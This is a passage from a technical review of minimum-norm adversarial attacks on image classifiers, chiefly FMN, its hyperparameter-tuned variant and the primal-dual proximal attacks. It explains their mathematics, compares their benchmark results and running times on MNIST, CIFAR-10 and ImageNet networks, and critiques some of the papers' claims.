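If FMN starts from a misclassified image, it first runs a ten-step binary search for a point near the boundary. It then doesn't need gradient steps to find the boundary, which helps when the gradients near the original image are poor.

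Treating the radius as an upper limit instead of an exact size lets the attack work in the other norms. In ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the ball is convex, and gradient steps followed by projection stop only where no small move inside the ball would lower the margin. If the margin is linear, such a point has the lowest margin in the ball. If the ball is also just large enough to reach the decision boundary, the attack has found the smallest perturbation.

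An attack that started at the ℓ1 solution (0.25, 0) would stay there with the ℓ1 projection but drift away with DDN's rescaling.

This argument does not cover the ℓ0 ball, which is not convex, and an early choice of pixels can be hard to undo. If the attack has changed the second pixel by 0.5 and the radius allows only one changed pixel, a gradient step adds 0.8α to the first pixel and 0.6α to the second, so the projection switches to the first pixel only if α is greater than 2.5. The attack can succeed with either pixel in this example, but on a real image it may keep pixels that do little to lower the margin. σ-zero, a specialised ℓ0 attack from 2024, later found sparser perturbations than FMN.

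### How Pintor and colleagues compared the attacks

The main experiments used 1,000 images for each of seven networks. Four classify MNIST digits: an undefended network (M1), the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ perturbations (M2), one trained on DDN's images (M3), and one trained for provable robustness (M4). The other three, all trained for robustness, classify CIFAR-10 photographs. C1 comes from Mądry and colleagues, and C3 was trained on DDN's images.

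Each attack could make about 1,000 queries per run, counting only forward passes. With backward passes included, a run of FMN takes about 2,000.

The results are query-distortion curves, a kind of plot that Brendel and colleagues had used in 2019. Each curve plots the median size of the smallest perturbations found so far against the number of queries. It drops early if the attack is fast and ends low if the attack is accurate. The perturbation size counts as zero for images that the network already misclassifies and as infinite for failed attacks.

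The curves understate the number of queries each attack would need in practice. Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the best result at each query count, so a point at 1,000 queries represents 10,000 or more. They also repeated the comparison with one setting per network, which is closer to what a user would do.

### Perturbation sizes with the best settings for each image

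These are the median sizes at 1,000 queries for untargeted attacks, using the best run for each image. A dash means the attack failed on at least half of the images.

| Norm | Attack | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Brendel–Bethge | 7 | 8 | 15 | 94 | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 7 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| ℓ1 | FAB | 6.60 | 3.08 | 14.23 | 109.4 | 4.79 | 5.17 | 8.79 |
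| ℓ1 | Brendel–Bethge | 6.26 | 5.81 | 13.16 | 5.44 | 3.75 | 4.29 | 8.62 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 5.57 | 2.95 | 12.04 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 3.43 | 8.26 |
| ℓ2 | FAB | 1.45 | 1.36 | 2.62 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ℓ2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 | 4.22 | 2.78 | – | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ℓ2 | Brendel–Bethge | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.61 | 1.61 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 1.46 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
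| ℓ2 | FMN | 1.41 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| ℓ∞ | FAB | 0.138 | 0.337 | 0.233 | 0.421 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| ℓ∞ | Brendel–Bethge | 0.138 | 0.330 | 0.227 | 0.402 | 0.032 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 0.134 | 0.339 | 0.226 | 0.404 | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.024 |

FMN's clearest advantage was in ℓ1, where it had the smallest median on all seven networks. On C1, its median of 3.04 was 19% below Brendel–Bethge's and 37% below FAB's. In ℓ0, its results were close to Brendel–Bethge's except on M4, where FMN changed 5 entries and Brendel–Bethge changed 94.

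The differences in the other two norms were small. On the CIFAR-10 networks, FMN's ℓ2 medians were at most about 3% below the next best, and its ℓ∞ medians were within 3% of Brendel–Bethge's on every network. On M4, FMN's ℓ2 median was 19% larger than DDN's (0.94 against 0.79). For targeted attacks in ℓ∞, FMN trailed Brendel–Bethge most on M2 (0.389 against 0.355).

Pintor and colleagues suggest that M2 and M4 have noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images, which would hinder FMN's first steps. In a flat region, FMN also greatly overestimates the distance to the decision boundary, because it divides the margin by a very small gradient. They propose averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the image, but do not test this.

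Two of the older attacks ran under less favourable conditions than in earlier papers. Carlini and Wagner's attack had nine rounds of at most 250 steps, whereas the long runs in the ALMA comparison allowed 10,000 steps per round. Pintor and colleagues started Brendel–Bethge from a random image of another class, whereas Brendel and colleagues started from the closest such image and got a median ℓ2 norm of 1.15 on M2, lower than both the 1.34 in the table and FMN's 1.23. FMN's lead on M2 is therefore uncertain, although the starting image may not explain the whole gap, because the tuning also differed.

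### One setting for all images

FMN compared better with the other attacks in the sparse norms when each attack had to use the same setting for every image. On C1, its ℓ1 median rose from 3.04 to 4.28, while Brendel–Bethge's rose from 3.75 to 7.02 and FAB failed on at least half of the images. In ℓ0 on M2, FMN's median rose from 9 entries to 33, and Brendel–Bethge's from 8 to 152. Random starting images probably hurt Brendel–Bethge more here, because its result for each image was no longer the best of several starts.

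In ℓ2, DDN had the smaller median on three networks (M1, M4 and C1), FMN had the smaller median on three others (M2, M3 and C2), and they tied on C3. The restriction raised DDN's median less than FMN's on five of the seven networks. On M1, for example, DDN's median rose from 1.46 to 1.47, while FMN's rose from 1.41 to 1.61. The paper's conclusion that FMN is less sensitive to its settings is therefore true in comparison with FAB and Brendel–Bethge in the sparse norms, but not in comparison with DDN.

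### Time per query and speed of convergence

An ℓ1 projection is more work than rescaling a vector, but it is still cheap compared with a pass through the network. The table gives milliseconds per query on C1 for untargeted attacks:

| Norm | DDN | FMN | Carlini–Wagner | Brendel–Bethge | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | – | 26.3 | – | 46.5 | – |
| ℓ1 | – | 27.3 | – | 32.6 | 84.0 |
| ℓ2 | 24.1 | 24.9 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 84.3 |
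| ℓ∞ | – | 24.8 | – | 61.3 | 84.6 |

FMN is 3% slower per query than DDN here. FAB takes more than three times as long because it computes a gradient for every class. Brendel–Bethge solves a separate optimisation problem at each step, which takes up a larger share of the time when the network is small. In targeted ℓ0 attacks on M1, Brendel–Bethge took 60.9 milliseconds per query and FMN took 5.1.

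To measure convergence, Pintor and colleagues counted the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own result at 1,000 queries. For ℓ1 on C1, FMN needed 48, FAB 124 and Brendel–Bethge 674. In ℓ2, DDN was usually faster than FMN on the CIFAR-10 networks, with 13 queries against 28 on C1, but on M4 DDN needed 474 and FMN 190.

This measure can favor an attack that settles early on a poor result. In untargeted ℓ0 attacks on M4, Brendel–Bethge appears faster than FMN because it needed 114 queries rather than 182, but those queries only brought it close to its own final median of 94 changed entries, while FMN came close to a final median of 5. A fairer measure would count the queries needed to reach a common target, such as the smallest perturbation any attack found.

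The FMN paper says the attack rarely needs more than 100 steps, but by its own measure the attack needed more in 13 of 56 combinations of network, norm and targeting. Ten of those were on M2 and M4. A short run is therefore most likely to overestimate the distance on networks like these, whose gradients are difficult to follow.

### Comparison with PGD on ImageNet

PGD looks for an error within a fixed radius, so Pintor and colleagues compared it with FMN by success rate. They attacked two undefended ImageNet networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, with 1,000 queries per image, and chose the settings on 20 other images.

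| Norm and radius | PGD, ResNet18 | FMN, ResNet18 | PGD, VGG16 | FMN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

FMN matched or beat PGD in every case, although it did not target a particular radius. PGD's settings may partly explain the ℓ∞ result. The smallest step Pintor and colleagues tried for PGD was 0.001, and if this is the change per entry, it is more than twice the radius. Each step would then move every entry to one edge of the permitted range or the other.

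An ℓ∞ radius of 0.0004 is also about a tenth of one 8-bit level, so rounding to 8 bits would remove the whole perturbation. The test therefore compares how well the two attacks optimise, but provides little evidence about usable adversarial images.

FMN's robust accuracies for the seven smaller networks mostly agreed with published figures at the same radii. The exception was C3, where FMN gave 65.5% instead of the published 67.9%. This may not be a real improvement, since sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 test images.

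### Tuning the loss, optimiser and schedule

FMN's perturbation step is an ordinary gradient step, so a user can replace the loss, the optimiser and the rule that shrinks the step size. In *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023) automated these choices for ℓ∞ attacks and tested nine robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

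The choice of loss made by far the largest difference. Across all combinations of optimiser and schedule, mean robust accuracy at radius 8/255 was between 64% and 68% with the logit margin, but between 83% and 96% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy therefore made the networks look much more robust than they are. AutoAttack's published results for the same networks average 64%. The tuning used only 100 images, so the figure for a single network has a standard error of about five percentage points.

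*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) extended the method and made two changes to FMN itself. It starts with an infinite radius, because estimating the first radius would need an extra gradient whenever the attack used another loss. In preliminary tests, the estimate made the first steps more efficient but hardly affected the final result. *HO-FMN* also replaced the step of Euclidean length 1 with the step that changes the loss fastest among those of length 1 in the chosen norm. In ℓ∞, this moves every entry by the same amount, so the step length no longer depends on the size of the image.

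HO-FMN chooses among three losses: the logit margin, cross-entropy, and the logit ratio that ALMA also uses. The optimiser is gradient descent, Adam or its variant AdaMax. Gradient descent can use either the cosine schedule or one that shortens the step when an image's loss stops improving, while Adam and AdaMax run without a schedule. These choices give 12 configurations, each with several numerical settings such as the initial step size and momentum.

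For each configuration, HO-FMN searches for settings that minimise the median perturbation size. It first runs FMN with eight sets of values spread over the search range and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the median for untried values and how uncertain each prediction is. HO-FMN then uses the model to choose 24 more sets, balancing low predicted medians against exploration of untested regions. Each of the 32 trials runs 200 steps on 128 images. The search must be repeated for every new network.

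### Gains and costs of tuning

Mura and colleagues tested nine CIFAR-10 networks and three ImageNet networks, each on 1,000 images not used for tuning. They compared the tuned attack with the original FMN and with APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack that adapts its step size. APGD ran without restarts, and the table uses the better of its two losses for each network. The tuned column uses the configuration that ranked first during tuning.

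| Networks | Radius | Original FMN | APGD | Tuned FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mean of nine | 8/255 | 68.1% | 65.7% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, mean of three | 4/255 | 61.7% | 60.2% | 59.5% |

Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points on all 12 networks. Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline, because the original FMN started with a step of 1, while Pintor and colleagues had tried only steps of 10 or more for ℓ∞.

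The comparison with APGD is closer than Mura and colleagues suggest. They report that HO-FMN beat APGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but they count whichever of three tuned configurations did best on the test images. The configuration that ranked first in tuning beat APGD on four networks, lost on four and tied on one. On ImageNet, it beat APGD on all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

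On CIFAR-10, the top configuration for every network used the logit ratio as its loss. Gradient descent with this loss and the cosine schedule ranked first on six of the nine networks and in the top three on the rest. That configuration is close to the original FMN, so most users could change the loss, tune the settings and skip the other 11 configurations. On ImageNet, the logit margin ranked first on two networks, so the logit ratio's advantage may not carry over.

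Cross-entropy also reached the top three on two CIFAR-10 networks, although its results in 2023 were very poor. The later version changed the first radius, the gradient step and the search procedure together, so the experiments do not show which change improved cross-entropy's results.

The order of the top configurations is partly due to chance. Their medians were often nearly identical, such as 0.04807 and 0.04818, and differences between batches of images are much larger. On one network, the same configuration had a median of 0.044 in tuning and 0.053 on the batch used for timing.

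One run on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, and tuning one configuration took 262.6 seconds, as long as 35 runs. Tuning all 12 configurations would take about 53 minutes, whereas attacking 1,000 images at the same speed would take about one minute. The tuning time is easiest to justify for a network that evaluators will test repeatedly or on many images.

Mura and colleagues also compared the running time of tuned FMN with that of APGD, which they turned into a minimum-norm attack by halving the interval of possible radii five times. On one batch, FMN took about 5 seconds and found a median distance of 0.053, while APGD took 18 to 20 seconds and found 0.054. The halving started from 32/255 and located each distance only to within 1/255, or about 0.004, so the difference in the medians doesn't show which attack is more accurate. FMN's time excludes tuning, which took 262.6 seconds for one configuration.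 FMN runs roughly 14 seconds faster per batch, so it makes up the tuning time after about 19 batches, or 2,400 images.

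## 2021: primal-dual and proximal attacks (PDGD and PDPGD)

A few months after FMN, Matyasko and Chau (2021) covered the same four norms by adjusting a penalty weight during the run, as ALMA does, rather than a radius as in FMN. Their first attack, primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), follows ordinary gradients and suits ℓ2. The second, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), replaces the gradient of the norm with a proximal operator, a step that reduces the perturbation's norm while keeping the perturbation close to its previous value. Such operators exist for ℓ0 and ℓ∞, the two norms that ALMA does not cover.

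### The attack as a two-player game

Matyasko and Chau describe the search as a game. The first player chooses δ to make this total small:

λ₁‖δ‖ + λ₂ log(1 + e^L).

The second player sets the two weights. It raises λ₂ while the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it after a misclassification. The perturbation δ is the primal variable and the weights are the dual variables, or multipliers, so the attacks are called primal-dual. The players are two update rules in the same loop, so each iteration takes one forward and one backward pass.

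Only the ratio w = λ₂/λ₁ affects which δ is best. In the two-pixel example, a perturbation of length t in the best ℓ2 direction gives a total proportional to

t + w log(1 + e^(1 − 5t)).

With w = 0.4, this is smallest at t = 0.2, on the boundary. With w = 1, it is smallest at t = 0.477, more than twice as far as necessary. If w is below about 0.27, it is smallest at the original image. The second player therefore has to bring w close to 0.4.

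It does so by multiplication. The attack increases or decreases the logarithm of λ₂ by a step size that starts at 0.1, then divides both weights by their sum so that they always add up to 1. From (0.5, 0.5), one increase leads to about (0.475, 0.525), and w grows from 1 to 1.105. Working with logarithms keeps the weights positive and lets them change by large factors. The step size falls linearly to 0.01 by the end of a 500-iteration run, but w could still change by a factor of nearly 10¹² if every update went the same way.

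The start can be slow, however. In the experiments, w starts at 0.1 and needs about 14 increases to reach 0.4, and for the first ten the original image still gives the smallest total. Matyasko and Chau suggest changing the initial weight to shorten this slow start. They also smooth the weight with a moving average, as ALMA does. But their updates use only the predicted class, like DDN's updates to its radius, while ALMA's depend on how badly the constraint is violated.

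### Why the players use different functions

The first player needs a gradient, but whether the network misclassifies the image is a yes/no condition without one. Matyasko and Chau therefore give this player the logistic loss, log(1 + e^L), which falls smoothly as the margin L falls. Its gradient fades only once the network misclassifies the image by a wide margin. Even if all the scores are multiplied by 1,000, the loss still has a large gradient at the original image, so a very confident network does not stop this attack as it can stop one that uses cross-entropy.

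The derivative of the total with respect to a weight is the value of the term that weight multiplies, so the second player doesn't need the network's gradient and can use the true yes/no constraint. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) introduced this division in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, for problems such as fairness rules that count a classifier's decisions. They point out that if both players used the smooth substitute, the solution would satisfy the substitute instead of the actual rule. In an attack the result would be worse, because the logistic loss is positive everywhere and a second player that tried to force it down to zero would raise the weight forever.

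The formula for the second player in *PDPGD* is misleading. The rule in the accompanying text requires a value that is positive before a success and negative after it, but the formula contains an indicator of misclassification, which would raise the weight after a success. Reversing the indicator wouldn't fully fix this, because its value would be zero after a success, which would leave the weight unchanged instead of lowering it.

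### A weak guarantee

Because the players optimise different functions, the game may have no efficiently computable Nash equilibrium, the usual kind of solution, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. Matyasko and Chau cite a theorem by Cotter and colleagues about a weaker equilibrium. In it, a point drawn at random from all those the algorithm visits will, on average, nearly satisfy the constraint and have a nearly minimal objective. An attacker needs one perturbation that works, but can infer little about any single perturbation from this average.

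The convergence proof for gradient steps also assumes that the objective and the smooth substitute are convex, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. For non-convex problems, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) replaces the gradient steps with an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that always finds a nearly optimal δ for the current weights. The oracle's error appears directly in the bound. Finding that δ for a neural network is about as hard as the original attack. Cotter and colleagues write that ordinary gradient steps have no guarantee on a non-convex problem.

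The logistic loss also does not fit the theorem as it stands, because the theorem compares the result with the best point at which the substitute is zero or less, and a loss that is always positive has no such point. Rescaling the loss and subtracting a constant would fix this and hardly change the algorithm, but the other gaps would remain. In practice the attack does not need to reach an equilibrium, since it keeps the smallest perturbation it has found that causes a misclassification.

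### Replacing the norm's gradient with a proximal step

PDGD takes the gradient of the whole objective, including the norm. This is slow for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because their gradients jump at corners. Even on convex problems, the error of gradient descent on such functions shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/T for smooth functions. PDGD doesn't work for ℓ0, because that norm has no useful gradient.

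PDPGD approximates only the loss and keeps the norm exact. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current δ, s the step size, and κ = λ₁/λ₂ the weight of the norm relative to the loss. The next perturbation is the u that minimises

κ‖u‖ + g·(u − δ) + ‖u − δ‖₂² / (2s).

The middle term is the linear approximation of the loss, and the last keeps u near δ, where the approximation is accurate. Completing the square turns this into

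κ‖u‖ + ‖u − (δ − sg)‖₂² / (2s),

apart from a constant. The update therefore has two parts. The attack takes an ordinary gradient step on the loss alone, to z = δ − sg, and then finds the u that minimises

λ‖u‖ + ½‖u − z‖₂², with λ = sκ.

This second part is the proximal operator. It restores the faster 1/T rate on convex problems and does not require differentiating the norm. The attack then clips the image to the box.

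### The operator for each norm

For ℓ1, the problem separates into one problem per entry. If z is positive and u stays positive, the derivative λ + u − z is zero at u = z − λ. If z is positive but smaller than λ, the best u is zero. For ℓ0, keeping an entry adds λ to the objective and setting it to zero adds z²/2, so the operator keeps only the entries whose absolute value is above √(2λ).

The Moreau decomposition also gives the operators for true norms. Each operator divides z by λ, projects the result onto the unit ball of the dual norm, multiplies by λ, and subtracts this from z. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. With z = (0.20, 0.15) and λ = 0.1, dividing gives (2, 1.5), and projecting onto the ℓ1 ball gives (0.75, 0.25). The operator therefore subtracts 0.075 from the first entry and 0.025 from the second, which leaves both at 0.125. The ℓ∞ operator lowers the largest entries to a common level,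 and the total amount it removes equals λ.

| Norm | λ | What the operator does | (0.20, 0.15) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | Moves every entry towards zero by λ, stopping at zero | (0.10, 0.05) |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 | Shortens the whole perturbation by λ, here from 0.25 to 0.15 | (0.12, 0.09) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | Lowers the largest entries to a common level, removing λ in total | (0.125, 0.125) |
| ℓ0 | 0.015 | Deletes entries of size √(2λ) ≈ 0.173 or less | (0.20, 0) |

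The formula for ℓ1 in *PDPGD* lacks an absolute value. It reads sign(z) · max(z − λ, 0), and the correct version is

sign(z) · max(|z| − λ, 0).

For z = −0.20 and λ = 0.1, the correct result is −0.10, but the formula in the paper gives zero. An attack that used it could only make pixels brighter. The ℓ0 formula has the same omission. Both are probably misprints, since the attack did well in both norms.

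The ℓ1 operator produces sparse changes, as a single step near the boundary shows. On the two-pixel boundary, the logistic loss has gradient (−2, −1.5). With s = 0.01 and κ = 2, the gradient step adds 0.02 to the first pixel's change and 0.015 to the second's, and the operator then subtracts 0.02 from each. The first change stays the same, while the second shrinks by 0.005 and keeps shrinking in later steps until it is exactly zero. ALMA's gradient steps on the ℓ1 norm rarely make a change exactly zero.

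### Counting pixels, and substitutes for ℓ0

A colour pixel has three channels, and an attacker who wants to alter few pixels gains nothing by leaving one channel of an altered pixel unchanged. Matyasko and Chau therefore group the channels and count a pixel once if any of them changes. Their operator removes the change to all three channels if the largest change is below √(2λ) in magnitude.

This rule only approximates the exact proximal operator. Deleting a pixel adds half the sum of its squared changes to the proximal objective, so the exact rule compares the Euclidean length of the three changes with √(2λ). With λ = 0.015, a change of 0.15 in all three channels has length 0.26, so the exact rule keeps it, but the approximation deletes it. The approximation therefore favours pixels whose change is concentrated in one channel.

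The ℓ0 operator can also block the search. From δ = 0, an entry becomes nonzero only if a single gradient step carries it past the threshold. With s = 0.01 and κ = 1, this threshold is 0.01 for ℓ1 and 0.141 for ℓ0. Smaller steps increase the ratio between the two, because the ℓ1 threshold shrinks in proportion to s and the ℓ0 threshold only with its square root.

Matyasko and Chau therefore also tried ℓ1, ℓ1/2 and ℓ2/3 as substitutes, all of which have proximal operators in closed form. The ℓ1/2 penalty adds up the square roots of the sizes of the changes. One change of 0.25 gives a penalty of 0.5, while 25 changes of 0.01 give 2.5, although both have an ℓ1 norm of 0.25. Like ℓ0, the penalty discourages spreading the perturbation out, but it still depends on the size of each change. The paper's tables give one ℓ0 result per network without separating the substitutes, so we can't tell how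 much each one helped.

### Combining the operator with Adam

In the experiments, PDPGD takes its steps with Proximal Adam (Melchior, Joseph and Moolekamp, 2019). Adam rescales each entry of the gradient by its typical size, so the proximal operator should measure distances with the same rescaling. Melchior and colleagues designed the method for convex problems and handled the rescaling with an inner loop of ordinary proximal steps.

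In their 2022 work on segmentation, Rony and colleagues object that the scaling in the operator still doesn't match the step size of the gradient step. They write that even on convex problems, a mismatched method that converges ends at a point other than the solution. As an extreme case, suppose the rescaling moves both pixels of the example by the same amount, and an unscaled ℓ1 operator then subtracts the same amount from both. The attack no longer favours the first pixel, so it moves toward (1/7, 1/7), with an ℓ1 norm of 0.286 instead of 0.25. A matching operator would subtract a third more from the second pixel than from the first, reducing the second to zero.

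Neither paper measures how much the mismatch affects PDPGD. *Proximal Adam algorithm for nonsmooth composite optimization and linear convergence* (2026) still describes the theoretical analysis of such methods as less complete than that of ordinary proximal steps, and its first convergence result for proximal Adam requires extra conditions on the momentum.

### An earlier proximal attack

Matyasko and Chau weren't the first to use proximal operators in an attack. Pooladian, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *A principled approach for generating adversarial images under non-smooth dissimilarity metrics*, had introduced ProxLogBarrier, which approaches the boundary from the other side. It starts from an image with enough added noise to fool the network and moves towards the original while minimising

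distance − λ log(−L).

The logarithm is a barrier whose penalty grows without limit as L rises towards zero, which keeps the search on the misclassified side. If a step crosses the boundary anyway, the attack backtracks along the line to the previous point. The weight λ falls every 30 iterations, so the search can get gradually closer to the boundary.

The barrier comes from *The LogBarrier adversarial attack* (2019), which used plain gradients and so needed a smooth approximation of ℓ∞. Pooladian and colleagues used proximal operators to handle ℓ∞ directly, as well as ℓ0 and total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels). Their formulas for ℓ1 and ℓ0 include the absolute values missing from those in *PDPGD*.

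ProxLogBarrier had its best results in ℓ0. With 900 iterations, it changed a median of 6 pixels on an ordinary MNIST network, compared with 11 for SparseFool. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for robustness, it changed 13, compared with 53 for the best of three other attacks. On ImageNet, it used the ℓ1 operator because the ℓ0 operator was too strict.

PDPGD has the advantage that it can start anywhere, because the logistic loss is defined on both sides of the boundary. Matyasko and Chau did not test ProxLogBarrier, so there is no direct evidence of which attack finds smaller perturbations.

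### Robust accuracy

Matyasko and Chau followed the design of Croce and Hein's FAB experiments, with the same radii, the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and three similarly trained networks for Restricted ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images per dataset. Each run of the new attacks started from a random perturbation and lasted 500 iterations. After the last restart, the attack continued from the best perturbation for another 500 iterations.

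The table shows robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the three networks and five radii. Lower figures mean stronger attacks. FAB and PGD had 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten on Restricted ImageNet. The last column gives the best of the remaining attacks. DAA is a fixed-budget attack, and CornerSearch is an ℓ0 attack that uses only the network's scores.

| Dataset | Norm | Primal-dual, 1 start | 10 starts | 100 starts | FAB | PGD | Brendel–Bethge | Best other attack |
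|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 57.4 | 56.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 | 56.2 | 57.5 | DAA, 55.9 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 36.6 | 33.9 | 33.1 | 34.7 | 45.6 | 39.6 | DDN, 42.8 |
| MNIST | ℓ1 | 41.2 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 37.8 | 58.6 | 48.8 | Elastic-net, 45.4 |
| MNIST | ℓ0 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 40.6 | – | 56.1 | 58.4 | CornerSearch, 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 31.8 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 32.8 | DAA, 31.7 |
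| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36.5 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 | Carlini–Wagner, 37.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 22.6 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 21.5 | 26.5 | 22.8 | Elastic-net, 20.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 | 31.7 | 27.3 | 25.0 | – | 35.2 | 47.9 | CornerSearch, 30.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 28.1 | 27.5 | – | 28.5 | 27.4 | 29.3 | DAA, 28.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 32.1 | 31.2 | – | 34.6 | 32.7 | 36.2 | DDN, 32.9 |
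| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ1 | 38.2 | 35.2 | – | 41.8 | 58.9 | 41.5 | Elastic-net, 36.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ0 | 33.4 | 28.8 | – | – | 46.6 | 46.3 | SparseFool, 49.2 |

With the most restarts, the primal-dual attacks had the lowest average in 11 of the 12 rows; the exception was ℓ∞ on Restricted ImageNet, where PGD was slightly stronger. As with FMN, their lead was widest in the sparse norms, and in ℓ∞ it was always below one percentage point.

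Much of the lead depends on restarts. With one start, the attacks beat every rival in only three rows, although many of those rivals had 10 or 100 restarts. Matyasko and Chau explain that the random start influences which wrong class the attack reaches. FAB targets the closest class, while the primal-dual attacks may need more random starts to reach it. The benefit of restarts varies greatly between networks. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, robust accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 2.5 was 65.3% after one start, 46.0% after ten and 37.8% after 100. On the CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of training, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 fell only from 48.8% to 48.5%.

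### Mean norms

Matyasko and Chau also report the mean perturbation size for attacks that minimise the norm. The CIFAR-10 results below are for the ordinary, ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks, in that order. Values in the ℓ0 row are numbers of pixels.

| Norm | Primal-dual, 100 starts | FAB, 100 restarts | Brendel–Bethge | Another rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0054 / 0.0232 / 0.0188 | 0.0056 / 0.0237 / 0.0194 | 0.0057 / 0.0250 / 0.0198 | DeepFool: 0.0077 / 0.0313 / 0.0259 |
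| ℓ2 | 0.202 / 0.695 / 0.682 | 0.206 / 0.715 / 0.698 | 0.215 / 0.762 / 0.722 | Carlini–Wagner: 0.213 / 0.728 / 0.712 |
| ℓ1 | 2.58 / 5.09 / 7.16 | 2.86 / 6.07 / 8.02 | 2.83 / 6.53 / 8.78 | Elastic-net: 2.90 / 5.63 / 7.79 |
| ℓ0 | 2.86 / 3.99 / 4.60 | – | 6.80 / 9.60 / 9.78 | CornerSearch: 3.98 / 5.76 / 6.50 |

DDN's ℓ2 means were 0.211, 0.751 and 0.738, or 4% to 8% above those of the primal-dual attack. Across all datasets and norms, the new attacks had the smallest mean in 35 of 36 cases. The exception was ℓ1 on the Restricted ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, where the elastic-net attack averaged 40.4 and PDPGD 47.9.

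The paper's text overstates the percentage gains because it divides each difference by the new attack's result. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, for example, the mean ℓ1 norm was 3.48 for FAB and 2.32 for PDPGD. This is a reduction of a third, but the paper reports it as 50%.

The closest competitors are missing altogether. Neither ALMA nor FMN appears in the comparison, although both make the same number of passes per iteration.

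### Running time, tuning and the extra iterations

A hundred starts of 500 iterations and the final 500 come to 50,500 gradients per image. That is about as many as the penalty attack averaged on MNIST in the 2018 tests, so the strongest results of the new attacks are not cheap ones. Ten starts take 5,500 gradients. In seconds for 1,000 images on one graphics card, with the ℓ2 version of each attack where several exist:

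| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, 1 start | – | – | 5,127 |
| Primal-dual, 10 starts | 122 | 1,157 | 29,335 |
| Primal-dual, 100 starts | 965 | 10,054 | – |
| DDN | 254 | 165 | 3,703 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 328 | 1,327 | 10,942 |
| FAB | 2,974 | 20,590 | 33,757 |
| PGD, five radii | 2,135 | 12,267 | 32,671 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 3,758 | 15,230 | 36,451 |
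| Elastic-net (ℓ1) | 4,812 | 16,222 | 46,762 |

In Matyasko and Chau's own ℓ2 timings, DDN was faster than their version with fewer restarts, taking a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 and also less time on Restricted ImageNet. They still write that only DeepFool and SparseFool, which are less accurate, are faster than this version. The proximal operator's running time is not always negligible, although they suggest it is. With ten starts, the ℓ∞ version took 17% longer than the ℓ2 version on CIFAR-10 and 78% longer on the much smaller MNIST networks.

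The final 500 iterations increase the total number of iterations by 1% for 100 starts but double it for one, so a "single run" in these experiments is 1,000 iterations. On Restricted ImageNet, ten starts took 5.7 times as long as one, close to the 5.5 expected from the iteration counts. The paper doesn't report results without the final stage, so how much it contributes is unknown.

The learning rate for δ also needs tuning. For each network, Matyasko and Chau tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in single-start runs and used the best value in the longer runs. The attacks don't need a search over penalty weights, but a user may still need these three trial runs, which the timings exclude. The paper doesn't mention using separate images to choose the learning rate, and choosing it on the test images would slightly inflate the results. Several rival attacks got at least as much tuning, including PGD, which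 was tried with 14 combinations of step size and loss. Carlini and Wagner's attack, the elastic-net attack and FAB ran with fixed settings, so part of the lead over those three may come from tuning.

When Matyasko and Chau gave PGD and their attacks the same total number of gradients, without restarts, the new attacks trailed PGD at first because of their slow start. With enough gradients, they overtook it in all four norms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Library*, a collection of attack code, now includes PDGD for ℓ2 and PDPGD for all four norms.

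### One constraint per pixel: attacking semantic segmentation

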